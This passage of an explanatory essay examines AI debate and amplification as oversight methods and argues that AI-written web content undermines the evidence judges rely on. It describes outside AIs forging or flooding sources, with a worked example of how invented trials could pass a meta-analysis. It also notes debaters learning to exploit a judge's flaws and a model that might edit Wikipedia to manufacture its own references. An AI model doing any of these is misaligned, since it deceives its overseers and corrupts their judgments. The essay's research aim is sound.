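# Evidence in AI debate and amplification when the web is full of AI-generated content

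## Debate, amplification and the judge's need for evidence

Debate and amplification are two proposed methods for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, two AI systems argue before a less informed judge, and each is rewarded for winning. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of a model answer them and combines the answers, and the model then trains on the result. Researchers at OpenAI published both proposals in 2018. Both belong to the field of scalable oversight, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes as the question of whether a limited overseer, using far fewer resources, can evaluate and steer a more capable system.

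Developers train a model by rewarding good outputs. For some tasks a computer can assign the reward, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with no such test, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science and delivers a paper with its code. The agent may have calculated hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then written up the most surprising one, which is a well-known way to get a spurious result. Even an expert would struggle to spot this from the finished work. If the judge rewards the paper anyway, the model learns to produce more like it. The judge needs a way to reward true answers over plausible ones, even though the model can tell the two apart better than the judge can.

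### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from a ladder of difficulty. Some tasks a person can demonstrate. Others a person cannot perform but can still judge, such as a robot's backflip. Higher up, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. A second AI could point the flaw out, but its objection may be flawed too, and so may the objection to that objection. Debate lets the chain run until it reaches something the judge can decide. The simplest version goes as follows:

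1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge's instructions can be as simple as "choose the agent who said the most useful true thing." Once training is over, the developer can stop after step 2 and use the answer.

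Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that Bali won't work because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent sees no statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, since Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska.

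The judge in this example never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The full case for an answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both agents are strong and choose their best line at every turn, the debate's result is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which opening move was best.

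Debate depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question. If it is true, the hope is that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Their clearest example is counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below a million, and the judge cannot count them all. Alice must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too. Bob names that half, and Alice must split it the same way. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

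The general form uses a little notation. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement that survives every possible reply. Longer debates add further alternations of "some" and "every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then under optimal play a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

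Later theorists found a serious gap in the central claim. A dishonest debater can sometimes easily produce a false argument whose flaw the opponent has no feasible way to locate. Li and colleagues offer the latest of several protocols that avoid these "obfuscated arguments" for a restricted class of questions. That work deals with what the debaters can compute. The holiday debate has a different weakness, because the judge needs facts that she cannot compute. She can test by herself whether a number is prime, but she has to already know how long an expedited passport takes or learn it from somewhere.

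### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, illustrate amplification with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Part of their tree of sub-questions looks like this:

- Which of the two designs is better?
  - Which is more useful?
  - Which costs less overall?
    - What will each cost to build?
      - What did comparable projects cost?
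    - What will each cost to maintain?

A person starts with a question and asks a copy of the current model a sub-question that would help answer it. After reading the reply, the person asks another. After a fixed number of replies, the person writes an answer to the original question. The model is then trained to produce that answer without the intermediate steps. To save human time, a second model is trained to imitate how the person asks sub-questions and combines the replies.

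At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those, and the person can then use its help with slightly harder questions, which the model learns next. Each round of training splits questions into subquestions only one level deep, but the levels build on one another. The finished model gives answers without keeping a record of the tree of subquestions behind them.

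Irving and colleagues thought of debate while trying to understand amplification, and they call the two approximately equivalent. Both break a question that is too hard for a person into pieces that a person can handle. The correspondence is exact in complexity theory, where one can define PSPACE through either adversarial games of polynomial length, as in debate, or recursion of polynomial depth, as in amplification. The model that answers questions in amplification corresponds to a debater, and the person who combines the answers corresponds to the judge in debate.

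Debate and amplification differ mainly in who chooses what to examine. In debate, the choice is made by an opponent, who benefits from finding a weak spot. In basic amplification, it is made by a person or a model imitating one. The two methods also differ in who answers the sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues point out that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each one, whereas a debater who answers a sub-question is already committed to a position on the main question.

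Neither debate nor amplification helps much with the questions at the bottom of the transit tree. The cost of comparable projects is a fact about the world that someone has to look up.

### Evidence that cannot be a lie

Irving and colleagues saw that a question may come with more material than any judge can examine, for example a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky, or the whole internet if the question is which article about cats is best. Their solution is to let the agents reveal small parts of the material as they argue, such as a region of the image or part of a webpage. They add that debate works only if the revealed context "cannot be a lie". Two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody shows the judge the coin. Even if both know the answer, one can say heads and the other tails, and a longer debate gives the judge no better reason to believe either.

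The condition allows selective evidence but not false evidence. A debater may show only the corner of a photograph that suits its case, because the opponent can reply by showing another corner. Evidence can be false in two ways. First, a debater might misreport the material. Software can prevent this by showing the judge the actual pixels or passage, as experimenters have done with verified quotes, which a program has matched word for word to a source document. Second, a debater might faithfully report material that somebody else has put falsehoods into. This can happen with material on the internet, but not with a photograph that stays in the developer's hands.

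The closed-world assumption is the often unstated premise that only the supervised AI and its overseers affect the information the judge relies on. (Logicians use the same phrase for a different rule, under which anything a database does not list as true counts as false.) The condition on revealed context is one instance of it. That condition requires that nobody has tampered with what the judge sees, but the rules of the game can stop only the debaters from tampering. In the notation above, H depends only on the question and the debaters' statements, so the formula does not include third parties.

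In the algorithmic puzzles on which Christiano and colleagues tried amplification, a mechanism immediately returns the correct answer to each lowest-level question. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers the theoretical limit of one form of amplification, which is a vast tree of humans consulting one another. Because the tree consists entirely of humans whose actions the developers control, he hopes to ensure that nothing else steers the result. Once a person in the tree opens a webpage, the page's writer also influences the result.

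In the passport example, suppose that a company selling trips to Bali runs an AI system that has published forty pages saying expedited passports take two weeks, when they really take ten. This is an outside AI, meaning that it is run by someone other than the developer doing the overseeing and isn't bound by that developer's rules or training. Bob reveals one of the pages. If Alice has read the same forty pages, she may believe them and not object. If she does object, she needs evidence to show the judge, but a page with the true figure looks no different from a page with the false one. Debate deters lying because a debater who is caught lying loses the game, but the company's system isn't a player, so it loses nothing in the game when Alice exposes it.

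People have always published mistakes and occasional frauds, and a debate judge can tolerate some of both if they are rare and unconnected with the question at hand. The closed-world assumption specifically excludes a party who can see what sort of evidence the judge will accept and can manufacture it.

Recent work still relies on a literature of this benign kind. In the running example of Li and colleagues, the judge would accept a statistical assumption if a majority of correct, published papers supported it. Each sub-claim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption, and the debate narrows to one of these sub-claims. Whoever judges it must decide whether that paper is correct, with little evidence except the paper itself and other papers.

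### An example: caffeine and learning

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, supply a question that runs into this problem directly: does caffeine improve learning in college students? Their imagined researcher wants a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies, and writes a plan for the AI to follow:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
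2. Keep only the sound ones. They must have no clear methodological flaws, and they must be randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Pool the results statistically.
4. Check what accounts for differences between the studies.

One model carries out the plan and shows its work, including text from each study to justify keeping it. A second model examines every step and may stop the process at one it thinks is wrong. For example, the first model might reject a study as flawed and estimate a three-quarters chance that a human rater would agree. If the second model objects, human raters judge only that step, out of a possibly enormous number. The first model wins if close to three quarters of the raters agree that the study is flawed; otherwise the second model wins.

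The question is a fair test because a judge cannot answer it from general knowledge. *Sleep hygiene, caffeine use, and academic performance among university students* cites a study of medical students in which those who drank one or two cups of coffee a day did better in examinations than both abstainers and heavier drinkers. This association does not prove that the coffee was responsible, and results did not consistently rise or fall with the amount students drank.

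In *Acute caffeine intervention and cognitive performance*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for trials in people aged 20 or under. They found 2,098 records and included 14 trials, with 250 participants in total. The pooled effect was small and positive, at 0.41 standard deviations. These trials measured reaction time, attention and similar abilities, mostly within about an hour of a dose, so none would qualify under the plan above. There are probably fewer trials on the plan's own question.

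The search is the first stage where an outside AI could interfere. It could fabricate, publishing a document whose factual content or claimed origin is false, in this case a report of a trial that never took place. Or it could flood, publishing so many documents, true or false, that they crowd other sources out of the results. Niu and colleagues searched indexed databases such as PubMed, where a forger would have to get past a journal or some other gatekeeper. An AI system searching the open web has less protection. Niu and colleagues also found two of their fourteen trials by following reference lists, which a forger can write too.

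The selection step relies on what is written in each trial's report, so a fabricated trial can pass it. Niu and colleagues scored each trial for features such as randomisation and blinding, and the average was about 9 out of 10. A forger can claim perfect randomisation, and can also claim final exams after six weeks to fit the review's criteria, because review teams commonly enter their plans in a public register, as this one did. Registration discourages researchers from changing the rules once they have seen the results, but it also lets a forger see what to write. When the second model objects and the question goes to human raters, they look for a flaw in the reported method, which a fabricated trial need not have.

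Anyone can repeat the arithmetic of pooling, so an outsider can influence the result only through the numbers that go in. A few invented trials would be enough. The largest of the fourteen trials had 40 participants, and three invented trials of that size would make up 120 of the resulting 370 participants, nearly a third. Niu and colleagues also planned to email the original researchers for any missing data, and an outsider could answer such an email under an invented researcher's name.

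The last step, the check on differences between studies, would catch a careless forger whose results stood far apart from the rest, but a careful forger could avoid detection. Niu and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new trial could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.11 to 0.72 standard deviations. Three invented trials that each reported 0.15 would fall inside that range and still pull the average down. The reviewers' test of removing one study at a time might also miss them, because at least two would always remain.

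## What a verified quote does and does not establish

Suppose that one of the invented caffeine trials turns up in a debate. Bob is arguing that caffeine does not improve learning, and he quotes a sentence from the trial's report: "Students who took caffeine scored no higher in final exams than students who took a placebo." Software searches the report, finds the sentence and marks the quote as verified. The judge might now believe any of three things:

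- The quote matches the document. The report contains these words in this order.
- The document supports the claim. Someone who read the whole report would agree that it counts against caffeine.
- The document is true. The trial took place and the students got those results.

The software has established only that the quote matches the text of the report. Anyone who reads further may find that most of the placebo group drank coffee on the morning of the exam, in which case the quote gives Bob very little support. But if the trial never took place, reading the rest of the report won't reveal that, because the forger wrote it too. Detecting the forgery takes evidence from outside the document, such as a reliable record of where it came from.

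Suppose the source is a science-fiction story instead of a report, and the question is why the captain turned the ship around. Bob quotes the line "We turned back because the fuel was gone." The software again checks that the quote appears in the text. The judge still has to decide whether the quote supports Bob's answer, since the captain may be lying to the crew. But the judge doesn't have to ask whether the story is true, because the text defines the right answer.

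The experiments that first showed debate helping a judge used stories of this kind, so they tested how well judges cope with selective quotation from a source that cannot be false.

### Debates over a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions. They chose ones that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but everyone got right with unlimited time. The texts were old science-fiction stories, about 28,000 characters long on average. Two debaters read the story, and one defended the correct answer while the other defended a tempting wrong one. The judge never saw the story and usually began with little idea which answer was right, giving each a chance of between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates.

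In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The interface highlighted the quotes so that the judge knew they were verbatim. A full round could therefore reveal about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to stop. To discourage judges from waiting until the whole story had come out, the experimenters scored them by the formula

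S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stayed at 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. One who became certain of the right answer after two extra rounds would score −0.1.

All the debaters and judges were human, and 12 of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. The experimenters compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert, assigned the wrong answer half the time, argues alone before the judge. The consultant had twice as much space per turn, so rounds in both formats contained the same amount of text. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The experimenters estimated the highest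 achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key.

Judges saw more verified text in consultancies than in debates (an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5%), but they still did worse. Although every highlighted quote was genuine, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer could pick passages that seemed to support it. These consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

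Michael and colleagues then tagged each mistaken judgement, about 25 in each format, with one or more causes. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, an opponent could supply that evidence, but in 46% of the mistakes the honest debater had left out something important when it was needed. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Michael and colleagues expect honest debaters to make fewer such omissions as they become more skilled, and dishonest consultants to get better at hiding things. They did not list false sources as a cause, because the quotes came from stories, and a story could not be a false source.

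The chance to reply seems to matter. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one and two turns on QuALITY questions and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues point out that a debater in those experiments faced at most one rebuttal and never had to defend an argument against it. The judges also could not ask questions. They did have 90 seconds with the story, and may have learned more from skimming it than from the snippets the debaters chose. The studies differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference explains the better result in 2023.

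Debate's advantage over consultancy also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 gave judges much less evidence than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended a wrong answer as a consultant than when it defended a right one.

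### How much the quotes contributed

A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from language models on the same kind of story. Their main debaters were two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which debated for three rounds. For each turn, the system generated 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive.

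The quotation tool is a short program. A debater puts tags around any passage it presents as a quote, and the program checks whether the passage appears in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels the quote as verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. The judge is told to trust only verified quotes.

Checking quotes against the source stops debaters from making up passages, which the weaker models in the experiment did more often than GPT-4-Turbo. But a plain text match accepts any fragment that appears in the source. From the sentence "There is no evidence that the captain lied", a debater could take the verified quote "the captain lied". The opponent would have to restore the missing words in the next turn.

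With debate, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had only the question and the two possible answers. The table lists these results with the earlier ones.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
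| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive improved model judges' accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive reduced it. This fits the central claim of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the source itself is not in question.

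In an appendix, they also report testing the effect of the quotation tool. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they ran debates and consultancies with arguments only, with quotes only, and with both. The judge did worst with arguments only, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It did best with quotes only, so adding the debaters' arguments to the quotes made it less accurate. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because human readers find them more natural.

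The original case for debate rests on the exchange of arguments. The result with quotes alone suggests that much of the benefit in this experiment came instead from the judge reading genuine extracts from a source that could not be wrong. That result comes from a single judge model, so it doesn't show that people would also do better without the arguments. Still, of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. The model judges also sometimes believed quotes that the tool had marked as unverified, despite their instructions.

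The human judges' mistakes followed the pattern of the year before. In 67% of the mistaken debate judgements, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes, often when the story contained a decisive one. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes. In consultancy, 74% of the mistakes happened when judges could not get the key evidence out of a consultant with the wrong answer. When a consultant produces no passage against its own side, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

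Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether these results held beyond science fiction, using models as judges. In three of their nine tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, and a program checked the quotes as before. One task used QuALITY again, and another used BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. For the third, they adapted GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, by using an expert's explanation of the correct answer as the hidden article.

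On these tasks debate beat consultancy, and all but the weakest judge did better with debate than with no help, but every judge did best when it could read the article itself. On text tasks without a hidden article, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate over answering alone. Debate was therefore most useful when it showed judges parts of a text they could not read themselves. Wikipedia articles and expert explanations describe the real world and could be wrong, but the experimenters did not test what happens when they are.

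Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. When they let the consultant choose its answer, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions whose articles were hidden from the judge, and judges did better with consultancy than with the equivalent form of debate. But when the model chose wrongly, which is when oversight matters most, judges noticed much more often in debate. They also doubt that a quotation tool is a realistic aid for people supervising systems far more capable than themselves. One of the mistakes they examined from tasks without an article involved a question that the judge could not have settled without verified outside information.

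More recently, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technical developments, with no hidden text or other shared source to quote from. Human judges went from 41% accuracy before the debate to 58% after it, while consultancy produced no improvement. By design, about half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, although that drop was not statistically significant. So people can benefit from a debate without verified quotes, but the human judges' final accuracy was well below the 84% and 88% in the experiments with stories. That comparison is rough because the questions were different.

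The experiments above only prompted models to debate, but researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues report that Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that judges became more accurate when debaters trained against copies of themselves. They also report that Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy in mathematics with a weaker model as judge, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's flaws.

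### Why a misleading quote has an answer

In the experiments with stories, both debaters had the same complete text, and nobody could change it. This is the simplest case of a closed corpus, a set of documents that no party can add to or change during the exercise.

In the captain example, Bob has quoted the line about the fuel. Alice, who says the captain turned back to avoid arrest, searches the same story and finds the captain's confession near the end: "I told them the tanks were dry. They were half full." She quotes it, and the software verifies the quote. Bob can't deny that the passage exists, and he can't add a scene showing that the captain misread the gauge. The judge has read only a few lines of a long story but now has good reason to believe Alice.

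Alice could do this because she had everything that Bob had. The text was also complete, so she could have challenged Bob to show where the story describes the fuel running out. If he had found no such passage, the judge could have concluded that there probably wasn't one. An honest debater may still overlook the right passage, as the error analyses show, but a more careful debater could find it.

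A fixed text also makes it safe for judges to reveal what would persuade them. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges told the debaters after each round how confident they were and what they still wanted to know. When the story is fixed, this feedback helps the debaters find the right passage. If the debaters quoted from the web instead, an outside AI that saw the judge's request could publish a page to satisfy it.

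Alice may be unable to rebut a quote from the web. If Bob quotes a report of a trial that never took place, she is unlikely to find a page saying that it didn't, however carefully she searches, because probably nobody has written one. If Bob fails to find a page, that proves little, because the web is too large to search completely. Finding one is also weaker evidence than finding a passage in a story, since someone may have put the page there for him to find.

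Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, they point out, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on verifiable evidence, such as quotes from "trusted sources or data". But if an outside AI has already published the invented version on a web page, the quotation tool will verify quotes from that page.

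### Systems that quoted from the open web

Before most of these debate experiments, two laboratories had built systems that answered questions with quotes from the live web. Neither system involved debate, but in both, people judged an AI's claims by the evidence it chose to show them.

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use the search engine Bing through a text-only browser, where it could search, follow links, scroll and quote. Whenever the model quoted a passage, the software checked that the text was on the page and recorded the extract along with the page's title and domain. The model then wrote an answer from the quotes it had collected. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human raters preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. With its references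 removed, they preferred the model's answers to the forum's highest-voted answers 69% of the time.

In training, the raters judged whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. They did not have to research the answers themselves, which the developers thought would be difficult and subjective. Software checked that the quotes matched their pages. The truth of a page affected the raters' judgments only through their impression of how trustworthy the source was.

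The developers also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. This was better than GPT-3 without a browser but worse than people. Some of its errors came from highly unreliable sources. For example, when asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

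*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that sent the user's question to Google Search, read the results and gave an answer with a single supporting quote. While the model was writing the quote, the software allowed it to produce only text that appeared in the source, so the quote was guaranteed to match. Human raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When the system could decline the 30% of questions it was least sure of, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

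Menick and colleagues had people assess their system's answers to TruthfulQA questions in two ways. Raters who saw the answers with their quotes found 59% plausible and supported. Raters who instead saw the answers with a list of correct and incorrect ones found only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

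Both of those pages were accurate, since Red Bull did use that slogan and the firemen in the novel do burn houses. The system wrongly treated a slogan and a novel as evidence about the real world, and the raters were too generous in judging whether the quotes supported its answers. The overall figures do not separate cases like these from pages that repeat a misconception as fact, but they do show that human approval of a genuine quote can be a poor guide to the truth even when nobody has forged anything.

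Menick and colleagues also identify a deeper problem with requiring a quote, which is that sometimes only the false answer has one. If no page in the search results states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, the system can quote the slogan "Red Bull gives you wings" for the false answer but has nothing to quote for the true one. It answered correctly on the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, because someone had published an article debunking it. Training a model to support its answers with quotes can therefore teach it to prefer a false answer that has a source over a true one that doesn't. This gives an advantage to anyone who publishes the only page on a subject.

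WebGPT scored 54% on TruthfulQA, while GopherCite scored 22%. Nakano and colleagues believe that WebGPT avoided misconceptions partly because Bing filters its results and partly because the raters' instructions favoured trustworthy sources. GopherCite passed documents to the model regardless of source. The two teams scored their answers differently, so the gap is only weak evidence that attention to sources helped.

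Both teams acknowledged these weaknesses. Menick and colleagues state that a complete approach must allow for fallible sources. They reject using a list of approved sites because even Wikipedia contains errors and bias, and no list would cover every claim that people want to check.

A model can also mislead with genuine sources. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training method rewards a model for finding references that raters will find convincing, whether or not these fairly represent the evidence. They expected the problem to get worse as models became more capable. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that looks persuasive to a reader who doesn't know that several later studies failed to replicate it.

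Nakano and colleagues considered that a model able to fill in web forms might create its own evidence, by editing Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference and then quoting it. They thought training would probably reinforce this behaviour if the model stumbled on it. They judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low, because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. This safeguard reflects the closed-world assumption, since it restricted only the model they were training and did not stop other people or AIs from editing Wikipedia.

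Both teams suggested debate, in which a second model could search for evidence against the answer and, for instance, quote the studies that failed to replicate the first one. This is a good remedy for selective quotation because the missing evidence exists and an opponent has a reason to find it. A false document is harder to counter because the opponent needs a source that the judge has better reason to trust. Menick and colleagues hoped that debate or amplification would help people decide which sources are reliable, while Khan and colleagues expected debaters to have trusted sources already.

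## How AI-generated text changes what a search returns

WebGPT and GopherCite, which quoted from live search results in 2021 and 2022, searched a web that people had written almost entirely. By the summer of 2026, AI had written or edited somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of all web pages, depending on how one counts. A judge can't tell from that share whether to trust a search result. Worries about AI on the web often run together three separate conditions:

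- AI has written much of the text.
- Much of the text is false.
- One origin dominates the search results, so pages that look independent all derive from the same source.

Any of these can be true without the others. A clinic that uses a chatbot to tidy its accurate page on caffeine adds to the amount of AI-written text but does no other harm. A fitness forum can spread a myth about coffee without AI. If two hundred newspapers reprint a university's press release about a caffeine trial, a search for the trial returns two hundred pages with a single origin, even though people wrote every word and the trial was sound.

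A debate could work well even if AI had written most of the web, as long as the text was accurate and came from many independent sources. The risks are that the text is false or that sources that look independent share an origin, and most of the available figures don't measure either risk.

### How much of the web is AI-written

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran a detector on 10,000 random English-language pages from the July 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The detector found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages.

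The detector, Open Pangram, is itself a language model. It looks for patterns of wording that AI produces more often than people do, and scores each text from 0 (all human) to 1 (all AI). The Pew Research Center, which ran the study, counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, so the 10% includes pages that a person wrote and AI then edited. Pew reports that the detector also flagged about 1% of pages collected before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Most of those were probably mistakes. A commercial version of the detector agreed with it on 96% of a larger set of pages. The detector is accurate enough to estimate an overall share, but not to determine who wrote a particular page.

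AI text was much more common on .com sites than on .edu and .gov sites. In samples from 2026, the detector flagged about 10% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. It also flagged between 0.2% and 0.6% of .edu and .gov pages from before ChatGPT existed, so the real increase there is small. The .gov figure is rough because the detector flagged only about five of the 669 pages sampled.

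The 10% figure covers pages of every age, including many that are too old for AI to have written. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and these are not a random sample, so the 35% may not hold for undated pages.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive first saved in each month from August 2022 to May 2025. By the end of that period, AI had written or helped to write about 35% of the new pages. Pew's figure is also 35%, but it covers everything dated from late 2022 to July 2026, so the match is partly a coincidence.

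Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies appear in search results, gives a higher estimate in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. It found that AI accounts for about 50% of new articles, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors, but its figure is probably higher mainly because of which pages it counted. Its sample included only dated pages that were labelled as articles in their code and that its own software classed as articles or lists. This excludes shop pages, home pages and most other web content.

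Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the largest sample, 5.1 million pages in many languages, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. This is more than double Pew's 10%, which is odd because both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens. They also corrected for AI text that detectors miss and human text that detectors wrongly flag. Both choices could raise the estimate, though it isn't clear by how much. Including languages other than English can't explain the gap, because they found more AI text in English.

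| Study | What it counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, any language, August 2026 | 24% |

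Visokay and colleagues also found that the AI-written share of all pages was growing faster, by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 and 8.1 since then. This can be true even if Graphite is right that the share among new articles has levelled off. If half of new pages are AI-written, the share among all pages keeps climbing towards half as old pages disappear and new ones arrive.

For someone choosing sources, the most useful finding may be that AI text is less common on well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In the least-linked tier, which includes many small-business and personal sites, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages. In the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union, it still appeared on 11.6%. Standardising the tiers for language, page length and type of domain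 hardly changed the pattern. These figures don't measure how much of the AI text is wrong.

### Whether the web has become less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues tried to measure accuracy directly. They used a language model to pick out up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics, and 50 people recruited online looked for evidence about these claims. They then tested whether months with more AI text had a higher share of refuted claims, as would be expected if AI text were making the web less accurate. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and small enough to be chance (p = 0.27).

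This is reassuring about ordinary errors, although a comparison across 33 months could miss a modest change. It is much less reassuring about fabrication, because only refuted claims counted as errors. The checkers could also mark a claim as supported, disputed or lacking enough evidence. They would probably have marked a report of an invented caffeine trial as lacking evidence, so it would not have counted.

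Dolezal and colleagues found that the average similarity in content between AI-written pages was 33% higher than between other pages, and that pages overall were more similar in months with more AI text. They attribute most of the growth in AI text to people trying to make money, not to coordinated campaigns. So the typical AI-written page is probably a roughly accurate rewrite of material already on other pages. Such pages add little falsehood to the web, but they make it easier for a search to return the same material many times.

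### From the web to the top ten results

A search engine returns a few pages out of millions, so AI text can be much more or less common in its results than on the web as a whole. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reports that in 2025 Graphite found AI had written only 14% of the articles in Google's results and 18% of those cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity. This suggested that search engines were filtering out much of the AI text.

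A later study by two Graphite employees found a higher share of AI-generated pages. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited in answer to about a thousand questions, and classed 38.9% of them as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The two studies used different detectors and questions, so exposure has not necessarily doubled since 2025. Most of the questions in the newer study asked for the best product, restaurant or the like, which marketing pages often cover. On more general questions, the June figure was 27.5%.

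Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, ran an experiment on how AI text gets from a collection of pages into search results. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten Google results for each. They then used a small language model to create two pools of articles:

- The content-farm pool had 20 articles per question. Each combined material from several of the original ten pages, in the way that a website chasing search traffic might.
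- The adversarial pool contained articles with plausible but wrong names and figures. These did not draw on the original pages.

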